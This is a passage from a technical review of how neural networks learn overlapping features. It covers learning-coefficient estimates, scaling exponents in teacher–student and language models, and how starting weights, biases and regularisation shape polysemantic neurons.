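| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 1 → 2 → 3 | 0.264 → 0.215 → 0.167 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 1 → 2 | 0.271 → 0.222 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 2 → 3 → 4 | 0.208 → 0.160 → 0.111 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺ | 3 → 4 → 5 → 5 | 0.153 → 0.104 → 0.069 → 0.062 |

Every step in the table except the last adds exactly one stored feature and uses up one plus. Dead ReLUs probably explain this pattern. A dropped feature with a positive bias has an open ReLU, so it still gets a gradient and its vector can grow. A feature with a strongly negative bias and a short vector gets no gradient. In the first three chains, the run stops once it has no pluses left, with two to four features still missing.

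The step from 5 to 5⁺ is different because the network stores nothing new and only changes the sixth output from zero to the feature's average. The sixth bias was probably close enough to zero for its ReLU to activate occasionally, which would have allowed this change.

It is less clear how a run leaves each square. The proofs show that the gradient vanishes there, but not which squares are saddles and which are shallow minima. Some plateaus may therefore end through slow exponential growth, as in the linear example, and others through a chance sequence of batches.

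### Estimating complexity during a run

Chen and colleagues estimated λ at regular intervals during each run. The estimator runs a short, noisy version of gradient descent from the current weights, with a pull back towards them, and measures how far the average loss along the way exceeds the loss at the start. The estimate is low if most directions are flat, because the weights can move without raising the loss much, and high if most directions are steep.

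In the individual runs the paper plots, the estimate jumped upwards at each transition as the loss dropped, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases". Separate estimates at the critical points, with settings tuned by hand, rise from 4.1 at 4⁺⁺⁻ to 5.8 at 4⁺ and 7.7 at the pentagon.

However, the estimator sometimes returned negative values during training, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. This happened at critical points with high loss and many flat directions. The noisy walk is meant to explore the area around one critical point, but at these points it could move into a region of lower loss, making the average loss on the walk lower than the loss at the start.

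Chen and colleagues reply that the estimates are still in the right order even where their values are wrong, and that smaller steps mostly fix the problem. They could not tune the step size for each plateau in advance because they did not know which critical points a run would visit. For the hand-tuned estimates, they discarded any walk that spent more than 5% of its samples below the loss of the critical point. The results were 7.7 for the pentagon, 9.9 for 5⁺ and 9.0 for the hexagon, where the theory gives 7, 8.5 and 8.5. Errors of this size affect comparisons between neighbouring arrangements, though not between a square and a hexagon.

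### Does every jump in training have a Bayesian counterpart?

The critical points that hold most of the posterior are among those where training stalls. Based on this and the opposing staircases, Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training moves from one critical point to another, most of the posterior also shifts from the first to the second at some number of examples.

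Leaving the constants aside, this requires only that λ rises when the loss falls. The two free energies then cross where

T / log T = (increase in λ) / (decrease in L)

which has a suitable solution if the right-hand side is large enough. If λ fell along with the loss, the second arrangement would be better at every T, and there would be no switch.

By this test, most of the observed transitions have an antecedent. For 4⁺ → 5, Chen and colleagues calculate a switch at about 380 examples, assuming that λ rises by 2. Their numerical estimate for 4⁺ implies a rise of only 1.2, which would put the switch near 240, so the prediction that a switch exists is more reliable than its predicted location.

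They count two transitions as inconclusive, 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻. The estimated λ rises from 1.9 to 2.1 in one case and from 1.62 to 1.69 in the other, but the estimates have standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.0. Taken at face value, the numbers put the switches at about 23 and 14 examples, which is too few for the free energy formula to be reliable. Small changes in λ or the constants could also remove the switches.

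If the posterior also goes through a chain of transitions in the same order as training does, the reduction in loss per unit of complexity (λ) must be smaller at each transition than at the one before. In the chain that leads to the pentagon, loss falls by 0.0292 per unit of λ in the step to 4⁺ and by 0.0286 in the step to 5. These values are in the required order, but the difference between them is far smaller than the uncertainty.

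A more basic difficulty is that the hypothesis had little chance of failing in this model. The 18 critical points form 153 pairs. Using theoretical values of λ where they exist and estimates elsewhere, the point with the lower loss also has the lower λ in only one pair, 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ and 4⁻⁻, and the difference there is smaller than the error of the estimates. Storing another feature lowers the loss but also constrains more of the weights, so almost any move to a lower loss raises the complexity. The opposing staircases would have appeared even if training had no deeper connection with the posterior. A harder test needs a system in which some available moves lower both the loss and the complexity, so that training could violate the hypothesis.

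The hypothesis is also weaker than it may sound, because it counts any change in the order of two regions, even if neither holds much of the posterior. For instance, the switch between the two pentagons, from 5 to 5⁺, would come at about 1,600 examples. By then, the formula gives the hexagon odds of more than a hundred million to one over the pentagon, so a sampler would practically never visit either version of the pentagon.

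The switch from pentagon to hexagon is the most prominent transition in the posterior, yet it is the one that never appeared in training. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which doesn't require every Bayesian transition to have a counterpart in training.

Chen and colleagues suggest distance or a barrier as an explanation, and their proofs also point to a more specific reason. Near the pentagon, the loss depends only on the five stored features, and it rises or stays level in every direction. The sixth feature's ReLU is dead, so its vector and bias receive no gradient from any training example. Noise between batches can move them only if they are already near the edge of the flat region. If the run has reached 5⁺ instead, the sixth ReLU is open, but moving in any direction except rotation raises the loss. An open ReLU passes on negative interference as well as positive, and the interference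 from five long vectors outweighs the benefit of starting to store a sixth feature.

With 1,000 examples, the formula favours the hexagon over the pentagon by 1,700 to 1, but the runs in the first experiment stopped at pentagons or squares, which have very low posterior probability. Their starting points partly explain this. A run that begins near a square with several dead features has already lost most of its routes to the hexagon. Neither experiment used the small random weights that training normally starts from.

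## Does overlap make features learn one by one or all together?

When features differ in frequency, the common ones grow first in the linear stage of training. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, networks with overlapping features instead seemed to learn them all in parallel, and for a while their loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time.

### The teacher and the student

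The teacher is a fixed network that supplies the correct outputs, and the student is the network in training. Each input has n = 1,024 features. Feature i is active with probability p_i, which is proportional to i^(−a). When a feature is active, its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probabilities add up to 1, so inputs have one active feature on average. At a = 1.1, the most common feature appears in 18% of inputs and the rarest in about one in 11,000.

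The teacher multiplies feature i by i^(−b). At b = 0 it copies its input, and at b = 0.5 it shrinks the last feature to 1/32 of its value. Because the loss squares the errors, b has the same effect as giving feature i an importance of i^(−2b).

Without overlap, the student is a single n × n matrix B with output Bx. With overlap, it compresses the input to m dimensions, applies an m × m matrix B and expands the result again:

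y = ReLU(WᵀBWx + c)

The biases are written c because b is already the teacher's exponent. The columns of W are random unit vectors. In the main experiments, W stays fixed and only B and c change. The loss is half the squared error, and every step uses fresh inputs.

### One feature after another

The case without overlap has a simple solution. Let s_i be the number by which the student multiplies feature i, starting near zero, and let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. The mean square of feature i is p_i/3, and if we ignore the small correlations between raw feature values, gradient descent gives

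ds_i/dt = (p_i/3)(i^(−b) − s_i)

s_i = i^(−b)(1 − e^(−p_i t/3))

L = (1/6) Σ_i p_i i^(−2b) e^(−2p_i t/3)

No feature has an S-shaped delay, because the student trains only one matrix. But it learns features at very different rates. At a = 1.1, the rarest feature takes 2,048 times as long to learn as the most common one.

At time t, the student has nearly finished learning the features with p_i well above 1/t and has hardly begun on those well below it. The boundary between the two groups is a front that moves from common to rare features, and its position i_c grows as t^(1/a). Most of the remaining loss comes from the features beyond the front:

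L ∝ Σ_{i>i_c} i^(−(a+2b)) ∝ i_c^(−(a+2b−1)) ∝ t^(−α), with α = (a + 2b − 1)/a

This requires a + 2b > 1 and a front far from both ends of the list. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, the front advances almost in proportion to t, but the loss from features beyond it falls only as i_c^(−0.1), because the many rare features together still contribute to it. The exponent is therefore 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The exponents fitted to the trained networks matched the formula.

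Without overlap, the loss does not have to decline slowly. If feature frequencies fall exponentially instead of as a power law, the same reasoning gives an exponent of about 1, and if they fall in a straight line to zero, it gives 2. Fits to the exact loss formula gave 0.98 and 1.98.

### All features at once

The paper's experiments with overlap used student widths from 32 to 1,024 and many combinations of a and b. In the middle of training, the loss fell with an exponent near 1 whatever the values of a and b. The paper plots fitted exponents only for widths of 128, 256 and 512.

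The decline ends at a floor set by the width, so narrow students work better when compute is limited and wide ones when there is more of it. With compute counted as t × m², the best width grew roughly as compute to the power 0.27.

The paper gives two kinds of evidence that the features improve in parallel. The first is a snapshot of B at t = 1,000. Without overlap, the student had learned about 400 of the 1,024 features, and the other diagonal entries were still at their starting values. With overlap, weights had grown throughout the matrix.

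However, a full matrix doesn't mean the features are learned in parallel, because learning only the first feature adds a multiple of W₁W₁ᵀ to B, which already changes nearly every entry. If W were a rotation, with m = n and all directions perpendicular, B would be just as full, but a linear student would still learn the features one by one at exactly the same rates as before. Mixing features across coordinates therefore doesn't change the order unless their directions also overlap.

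The second kind of evidence, plots of the loss on each output, is better. Without overlap, the losses fall one after another, while with overlap they stay at similar levels and fall together. But the loss on an output combines two errors, poor reconstruction when its feature is active and false outputs when it is not. In runs with a = 1.1 and b = 0, the total loss was on the order of 0.01, or about 0.00001 per output if spread evenly. A student that always output zero for the rarest feature would have a loss of 0.000015 on that output. The student could therefore still reconstruct the rarest features badly even when the losses are equal.

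### How overlap evens out the gradients

The paper's explanation is that random directions mix common and rare features in every hidden dimension, so that no part of B receives a signal from rare features alone. The first steps of a linear student make this concrete. Starting from B = 0 with b = 0, the student's response to feature i on its own output, W_iᵀBW_i, grows at the rate

p_i/3 + (1/3) Σ_{j≠i} p_j(W_i·W_j)² ≈ p_i/3 + 1/(3m)

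The first term comes from inputs in which feature i is active. The second comes from the other features' overlap with feature i, because the squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/m. The first term is larger only if p_i is above 1/m. With a = 1.1 and m = 512, this holds for the 60 most common features. The other 964 start to improve at nearly the same rate, however rare they are. At m = 32, only four features start to improve clearly faster than the rest.

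A student can thus improve on a feature that was absent from its training data, because W supplies every feature's direction in advance and, at b = 0, the teacher treats all features alike. If B grows towards a multiple of the identity matrix, the student learns all the features together.

The paper works out two limiting cases for a linear student. In one, groups of features share a single direction, so their gradients add and the group learns quickly, but the student can't separate its members. In the other, n is much larger than m and the directions are random. Averaged over many choices of W, all of B then converges at a single rate, proportional to (n/m)².

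Neither case explains an exponent of 1. A single rate would make the loss fall exponentially to its floor rather than as a power law. The average also describes a single run with a fixed W poorly. At a = 1.1 and m = 512, the most common feature alone makes the input signal along one direction about 90 times as strong as the average.

The ReLU and the biases must account for much of the drop in loss. A linear student with fixed random directions can remove, on average, only a fraction m/n of the initial loss. For m = 512 this is half, which lowers the loss from 0.167 to 0.083, so reaching losses near 0.01 depends on suppressing interference. The paper reports that the exponent near 1 appears only with both the ReLU and the biases, and calls the origin of the 1/t law "mostly elusive".

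The students without overlap have neither a ReLU nor biases, so the comparison changes more than the overlap. Adding them would probably make little difference to this baseline. Its outputs are already non-negative, so a ReLU would not change them, and at a = 1.1 and b = 0 the best constant biases would lower the initial loss by less than 4%.

### How large is the speed-up?

The paper describes overlap as an acceleration of up to tenfold. This figure compares the exponents, 1 and 0.09, and not the lengths of training runs. The formula for the case without overlap shows how much depends on the data:

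| a | b | α without overlap | Factor by which t must grow to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 3.6 |
| any | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The overlapping students have an exponent of 1, so t only has to double. The tenfold figure comes from the first row. At b = 0.5, the exponent without overlap is also 1 for every a, so overlap doesn't improve it. For larger b, the exponent without overlap would exceed 1, and learning with overlap would be slower if its exponent stayed at 1, but the experiments stop at b = 0.5.

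Even the first row overstates the contrast, because an exponent of 0.09 assumes infinitely many rarer features. With only 1,024 features, the loss falls more steeply on logarithmic axes as the front nears the end of the list. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, the loss formula gives a slope of 0.26 when the front is at feature 5, 0.44 at feature 40 and 0.9 at feature 200. A fit that includes an added constant can still return 0.09, because leaving out the features beyond 1,024 acts like subtracting a constant from the loss.

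Overlap still helps in the middle of training. In the paper's plot, the loss of an overlapping student of width 512 dips clearly below the theoretical curve for a student without overlap, then levels off. The overlapping student's many small errors add up to less than the errors on all the rare features that the other student has not yet begun to learn. The loss of the student without overlap has no floor, so it ends up lower if training continues for long enough.

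### What happens when the directions are trained?

Because W is fixed, the study shows how overlap affects learning but not how overlap forms. A feature's dimensionality D_i depends only on W, so at m = 512 every feature has about a third of a dimension throughout training. The jumps in dimensionality seen in the toy model therefore cannot occur. The plateau at all-zero weights cannot occur either, because B = 0 is not a critical point for a linear student with fixed directions.

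An appendix reports the same experiment with trainable directions in both the compression and the expansion, for a = 1.1 and b = 0. At m = 128, the student then has 17 times as many trainable weights. The exponents were 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99 for widths of 128, 256 and 512, and the loss was about 0.001 lower than with fixed directions. The first exponent is almost four standard errors above 1, so the data support the claim that the exponent is near 1 better than the claim that it is a universal constant.

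Of the study's runs, these come closest to forming superposition, but their directions also start out random, so they overlap from the beginning. The fits cover only t from about 1,000 to 10,000 and only the total loss, which can hide small jumps.

The model may learn features in order of frequency early in training and in parallel later. In the toy model, the vectors start tiny. The shared term 1/(3m) requires full-length directions, so it is missing at first, and common features should grow ahead of rare ones while the directions form. Once many directions are in place, changes that help common features can help rare ones too. No experiment has yet followed individual features through both stages in this model.

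Trained networks may also end up treating features unevenly. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) compared loss functions for networks that compute with 100 features. When trained with squared error, the network handled half of the features, and its error on the other half was close to what it would have been if the network had done nothing. When the loss instead raised errors to a higher power, the error was spread almost evenly across features for every power tested, from 2.5 to 8. The teacher–student study used squared error throughout, so the loss function alone can't explain its even losses.

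### Do language models learn this fast?

The teacher–student paper suggests that large language models may benefit from the same acceleration, since they also represent far more features than they have dimensions. However, their measured losses fall more slowly. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) evaluated saved checkpoints from the open language model families Pythia and OLMo. After subtracting the loss that more training cannot remove, they found that the remaining loss fell roughly as t^(−1/3). In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) report fitted exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. At an exponent of 1/3, halving the remaining loss takes eight times as long, compared with twice as long at an exponent of 1.

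The proposed cause is the softmax, which turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. To put nearly all the probability on one token, the model must keep increasing the scale β of its scores. The remaining loss then comes mostly from inputs on which the two highest scores nearly tie, and the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/β. The gradient with respect to β is therefore proportional to 1/β², so β grows with training time t as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). This explanation doesn't apply to the teacher–student model, which has no softmax.

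The slow decline remains when squared error replaces the final softmax and its loss. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to match another model's scores directly. The loss still had a tail with an exponent near 1/3. They trace this tail to attention, which selects the earlier tokens the model draws on and has its own softmaxes.

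None of this rules out parallel learning. If one part of the loss falls as 1/t and another as t^(−1/3), training for 1,000 times as long shrinks the first part 1,000-fold and the second only tenfold. The slow part soon makes up most of the total loss, so we can't tell from it in what order a language model learns its features.

Liu and Gore, who both worked on the teacher–student study, have become more cautious about the connection. They later cited the study only as preliminary evidence that other kinds of scaling behaviour exist. They also suggest that the exponent may depend on the data early in training, while the predicted distributions are still fairly flat, and reach 1/3 only later. A theory based on the statistics of language predicts an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for the early stage. If so, a language model could still learn common features first at the start of a run, when its feature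 directions are also taking shape.

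## How much does the random starting point decide?

In small networks, the starting weights can determine whether a run reaches the best arrangement. In large networks, they make little difference to the loss, but they still influence which features the network stores and which of those share a neuron. They can also cause features to share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own.

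### Getting stuck

With two equally important features in one dimension, a run can get stuck depending on the signs of its starting weights. At p = 0.1, small random weights with opposite signs become an antipodal pair. If their signs match, the loss settles near 0.03, ten times that of the antipodal pair. To reach the antipodal pair from there, one weight would have to pass through zero, where the network stores only the other feature and the loss is at least 0.0308, slightly higher than where the run settled. Gradient descent with very small steps never increases the loss, so the weight can't cross zero.

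Each case occurs half the time. But the barrier is only a few percent of the loss, so noisy batches or large steps may carry some runs across it.

The usual remedy is to train several times from new random weights and keep the best result, as Elhage and colleagues did for their models with two hidden dimensions. In the example above, the chance that ten starts all have matching signs is less than one in a thousand. But if only one run in a hundred reaches the best arrangement, ten runs will miss it about 90% of the time, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it. The lowest loss among several runs is therefore only an upper limit on the lowest loss the network could reach.

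The random starting point matters less in large networks like those of Guo and colleagues, where the loss hardly varies between seeds. In these networks, the seed mainly affects which of many identical features the network stores.

### Different neurons, same loss

Two training runs can reach the same loss with very different neurons. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) studied this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. In their setup, a fixed random matrix compresses 512 features into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of ReLU neurons and a linear output layer is trained to recover all 512 features from those numbers. Each feature is active with probability 1/64, so an input has eight active features on average.

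The bottleneck comes before the network. The hidden layer usually has m = 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, so each feature could have its own neuron.

Jermyn and colleagues switched on one feature at a time at full strength and divided each neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses. This ratio is 1 for a neuron that responds to only one feature. They called a neuron monosemantic if its ratio was above 0.999.

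Networks trained at different learning rates reached almost the same loss, slightly lower at the higher rates, but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

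Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which suppress weak interference as they do in the toy model, while polysemantic neurons had moderately positive biases.

Jermyn and colleagues lean weakly towards the view that these solutions are separate minima, with no path of equal loss between them. They argue that if such a path existed, the number of monosemantic neurons should keep drifting after the loss has levelled off. In their widest networks, the number did keep rising then. They suspect that some of these networks needed more training, so the rise doesn't refute their view, but it weakens their argument.

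### Steering a run through its starting biases

If monosemantic neurons have negative biases, starting with negative biases might produce more of them. Jermyn and colleagues lowered all the starting biases by 1. A neuron's typical input at the start was only about √p, or 1/8, so no neuron fired and the gradient was zero. A slight weight decay on the biases then pulled them back towards zero until some neurons began to fire and ordinary training could start. They turned the decay off for the second half of the run so that the final weights would not be a compromise between reducing the loss and shrinking the biases.

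The networks now became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a comparable loss. The exact starting bias hardly mattered as long as it was below about −√p. In that range, 30–50% of the neurons were monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature. The number dropped quickly for starting biases closer to zero. A likely reason is that a neuron with a very negative bias first fires on the inputs that excite it most, so the feature it happens to match best has an early advantage.

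One group of polysemantic neurons, those with positive biases, survived in every run. With 64 input numbers, there were always exactly 65 of them. Counting only biases above 0.05, there were 33 for 32 input numbers and 130 for 128. Together these neurons compute a roughly linear function of the input, which can have at most as many independent components as there are input numbers. Jermyn and colleagues could not explain why there is usually one more neuron than that.

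The width of the hidden layer decided whether the monosemantic solutions were better or worse:

| Neurons m (n = 512) | Loss after a negative-bias start, compared with a start near zero |
|---|---|
| 16–128 | Indistinguishable |
| 256–512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Slightly lower |

Sharing neurons between features helps a little when there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. When there are more neurons than features, sharing hurts slightly, but some training runs still end up with it.

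Even with enough neurons, a model may not form monosemantic ones if too many features are active at once. Monosemantic neurons gradually disappeared once an average input had about 16 active features, a quarter of the number of input dimensions, and almost none were left at around 128.

How well the method works also depends on the task. In another version, the network had to output the absolute value of the difference between two feature vectors. More monosemantic solutions had a clearly lower loss on this task, so networks that settled in less monosemantic minima performed worse. Negative starting biases did not reliably prevent this, and getting mostly monosemantic networks also required a high learning rate or a slower decay of the biases.

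### When the start fixes the directions

In some networks, the random start determines the final directions almost completely. Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, proved this for a network that compresses n features into m numbers and keeps only their signs:

h = sign(Wx), x' = Ah

The readout A is linear, with no ReLU after it. Taking signs makes the size of W irrelevant, so the network can't reach a linear regime by shrinking its weights.

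The theorem covers sparse Gaussian data, in which each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise follows a bell curve, scaled so that the feature's overall variance is 1. Kögler and colleagues solve for the best A at every step, move W by gradient descent and rescale its rows to length 1. They let n and m grow with m/n fixed below 1. In this limit, W follows the same path as it would if the data were not sparse. Its singular vectors stay as they were at the start while its singular values all approach 1, much as in the linear stage of the toy model.

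The final loss per feature is

1 − (2/π)(m/n)

and p does not appear in it. A short calculation shows where it comes from. Suppose that the rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1, and that A is a multiple α of Wᵀ. If y is the input to one sign function, the best α is the average of |y|, and the loss becomes

1 − (m/n)(average of |y|)²

A random row mixes so many features that y is nearly Gaussian for any p, and the average of |y| is √(2/π), or 0.80. A row that contains only one feature has y = x_i, and the average of |y| is only 0.80√p. Single-feature rows are therefore worse at every level of sparsity.

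No other set of perpendicular rows does better either. For a given set of active features, y is Gaussian, and making its variance differ between inputs can only lower the average of |y|. The limit seems to come from the linear readout rather than from gradient descent, which finds about the best solution that such a readout allows.

With a different distribution, gradient descent can find individual features. If each active value is +1/√p or −1/√p with equal probability, the average of |x_i| is √p, so devoting each row to one feature is better when p is above 2/π, or about 0.64. In experiments with 200 features and 200 hidden units, the trained networks' W was a random rotation when p was below this value, and every hidden unit represented one feature when p was above it.

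The random starting point still affected training above the switching point. At p = 0.8, the loss quickly fell to 0.36, the value for a random rotation, and stayed there for a while before dropping to 0.2. The plateau grew longer as p approached the switching point. Kögler and colleagues suggest that the rising number of zeros makes the gradients noisier, which obscures the direction off the plateau, but they have no theory of how long the escape takes.

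They then added a trainable nonlinear function after the readout. The loss on sparse Gaussian data fell below the old limit, yet the rows of W were still perpendicular. Treating W as a random rotation was enough to make the theory match the experiment. A network can thus learn to use sparsity through its readout even when its directions are unrelated to the individual features. The large ReLU networks of Guo and colleagues and of Cowsik and colleagues are similar in this respect, since their overlaps look like noise.

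### Sharing a neuron by accident

Random initial weights can also make features overlap in a network that has enough neurons to represent them separately. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. It occurs when two features happen to start with their largest weights on the same neuron and training strengthens the overlap. In the paper, either regularisation or noise in the neurons' activations can cause this strengthening.

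An earlier report by members of the same group, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through the case of regularisation. The network is x' = ReLU(WᵀWx), without biases, and it has at least as many neurons as features. Every input has exactly one active feature, with value 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute activations. For these inputs the activations are just the entries of W_i, so the loss is

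L = Σ_i [(1 − ||W_i||²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i·W_j)² + λ Σ_k |W_ik|]

where W_ik is the weight of feature i on neuron k.

The penalty makes individual neurons matter in a way they don't in the basic toy model, because the best arrangement now puts all of each feature's weight on one neuron.

If we ignore interference and constant factors, the weights follow

dW_ik/dt = (1 − ||W_i||²)W_ik − λ sign(W_ik)

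The first term lengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shortens all of them at the same rate. Weights above λ/(1 − ||W_i||²) grow and the rest shrink. Once the vector's length has settled, this threshold is

Σ_k W_ik² / Σ_k |W_ik|

which is an average of the weights that counts large ones more heavily. For weights of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.35 it is 0.504, so only the first one grows. As small weights disappear, the threshold rises and removes larger ones. The number of surviving weights falls roughly as 1/(λt)², until a single weight is left after a time of about 1/λ. The winner is usually the weight that was largest at the start.

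Suppose that features i and j have their largest weights on the same neuron. If the signs match, each feature causes a false output on the other, and training pushes both weights toward zero. The smaller weight usually reaches zero, and its feature has to be represented on another neuron. If the signs are opposite, W_i·W_j is negative and the ReLU removes the interference, so both features stay on that neuron as an antipodal pair.

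### How many neurons end up shared?

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. The two members of a pair have their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and those weights have opposite signs with probability 1/2. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/(4m)

With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, this formula gives 16 shared neurons, even though three-quarters of the layer could stay empty. The group trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. As the number of neurons, m, increased, the number of shared neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

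The formula works even when m = n, which is a little surprising because several features then often start on the same neuron, and the formula counts every pair among them. Counting the neurons where at least one feature of each sign starts gives about 40 instead of 64.

The features that lose a collision probably make up the difference. Each neuron has two places, one positive and one negative, and each place can hold one feature. If n features fill the 2m places at random, the expected number of neurons with both places full is

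n(n − 1) / (2(2m − 1))

which is 64 for m = n = 256 and close to n²/(4m) in general. So the final count is what one would expect if training picked at random from all the arrangements that reconstruct the features perfectly with one neuron per feature. Pairs are common in this model because most of these arrangements contain some. At m = n = 256, fewer than one in 10⁷⁵ has no shared neuron.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) uses a similar counting argument to explain why networks trained on other problems also had polysemantic neurons despite having fewer features than neurons. The argument is that a computation has many more encodings with overlapping sets of neurons than without, and therefore probably many more local minima of that kind for gradient descent to end in. But a count of minima does not measure how likely training is to reach each one. Most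 runs could end in a few of the minima, as the negative starting biases of Jermyn and colleagues show.

### What if the features occur together?

The accidental pairs do no harm because the training data never activate two features at once. In a comment on *Incidental polysemanticity*, a reader predicted that the pairs would mostly disappear if features occurred independently and sometimes at the same time. One of the researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, and expected the competition between neurons to dominate in most cases, but agreed that somebody should measure the effect.

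A finished pair of features, i and j, is stable even if the two often occur together, but only because of the penalty on weights. To separate from feature i, feature j would have to grow a small weight ε on a free neuron. This would raise the penalty in proportion to ε but reduce the overlap with feature i only in proportion to ε². For small enough ε, the added penalty therefore outweighs the benefit of less overlap.

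Pairs could still fail to form if features are often active together. Early in training, each feature's vector is spread over many neurons, and inputs with two active features would push opposed vectors towards a right angle before either has settled on a neuron.

Accidental pairs count as superposition under the stricter definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, because the two features' directions overlap and a ReLU readout recovers both features. They don't count under the usual definition, which requires more features than dimensions, because this network has at least as many dimensions as features.

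### Scarcity and accident

The older explanation of polysemantic neurons is that a network has too little room to give each feature its own neuron. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* treats this room as a limited budget. When room is scarce, sharing a neuron lowers the loss, but two features can also come to share one by accident, even when sharing doesn't lower the loss.

The two explanations make different predictions about wider layers. For 256 features, with at most two per neuron, the numbers are:

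| Neurons m | Fewest shared neurons needed to store every feature | Shared neurons if features fill the places at random |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 192 | 64 | 85 |
| 256 | 0 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 0 | 4 |

Sharing caused by scarcity ends at m = n, when there are as many neurons as features. Accidental sharing fades slowly as m grows, and the expected number of cases falls to one only when m reaches n²/4, which is 16,384 neurons for these 256 features and 25 million for 10,000 features. Widening a layer can therefore fix scarcity, though it takes many extra neurons, but it is impractical as a way to remove accidental sharing. A better starting point or a small intervention during training could do that without any extra neurons.

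Scarcity and the random starting weights can both cause sharing in the same layer. At m = 192, scarcity forces 64 neurons to be shared, and random filling adds another 21. Scarcity can also determine how many features must share, while the starting weights determine which ones do. Lecomte and colleagues present their account as an addition to the older one, and *Spectral Superposition* also treats the two as complementary.

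In the experiments of Jermyn and colleagues, polysemantic neurons help the network cope with the interference caused by having only 64 numbers of input. A shortage of neurons can't explain them, because they persisted even when there were twice as many neurons as features. They aren't accidental pairs either. With 512 features and 1,024 neurons, 65 remained after a negative-bias start, close to the 64 shared neurons that the formula for accidents predicts. But that number changed with the size of the input, and those neurons responded to many features rather than to two.

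### Telling them apart in a trained network

You can't tell why a neuron is shared by looking at it. An antipodal pair has the same weights whether or not the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the trained network alone is enough to identify the cause or a record of its training is also needed. It also leaves open which cause accounts for most polysemantic neurons in real networks.

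Retraining with a different seed only sometimes shows why two features share a neuron. If they share it by accident, the pairing should change from run to run. If the same two features share a neuron every time, something in the data probably brings them together, as with the features in the toy model that never occur together and end up in opposite directions. But if the pairings change, a shortage of neurons could still be the cause, because the seed can also decide among equally good pairings in a crowded network.

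A more direct test is to add a neuron and see whether the features separate. The group suggests copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and training further. Each copy might then come to represent one feature. Their own model implies that this should work only about half the time, since both features may end up on the same copy again. Each repetition would separate half of the remaining pairs. If the features separate and the loss stays the same, the sharing was unnecessary. In a crowded network, the extra neuron should lower the loss, and other features may compete for it.

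Most of this evidence comes from synthetic features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) sets up a test with features learned from natural language. It takes one layer of a language model trained to use only a few of its 8,192 neurons at a time, and trains a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it. After 50,000 steps, the dense layer reproduced the outputs with a normalised squared error of 0.078. The eightfold compression deliberately makes neurons scarce, so any polysemantic neurons in the dense layer could be due to that scarcity.

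Training a dense layer with the full 8,192 neurons on the same task would separate the two explanations. If each neuron of the original layer counts as one feature and scarcity is the only cause of sharing, no neurons should be shared at that width. If the layer instead behaved like the small model with the L1 penalty, about 2,000 of its neurons would be shared by accident.

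## How do regularisation, noise and the optimiser change the overlap?

The training procedure can change how much features overlap even when the data, architecture and starting weights are fixed. Weight decay has the clearest effect. In toy models, it can take a network from storing about one feature per dimension to storing nearly all the features. Training on deliberately perturbed inputs reduces overlap, but the effect is smaller.

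### Weight decay and its opposite

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, independently of the gradient. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used it to control superposition in the toy model. Their decay strength γ can also be negative. At learning rate η, each step makes one of these changes in addition to the usual update:

γ ≥ 0: W_i → W_i − ηγW_i

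γ < 0: W_i → W_i + η|γ|(1 − ||W_i||)Ŵ_i

Here Ŵ_i is again W_i rescaled to length 1. A positive γ pulls every vector towards zero, while a negative γ pulls each vector's length towards 1, lengthening short vectors and shortening long ones. The biases have no decay.

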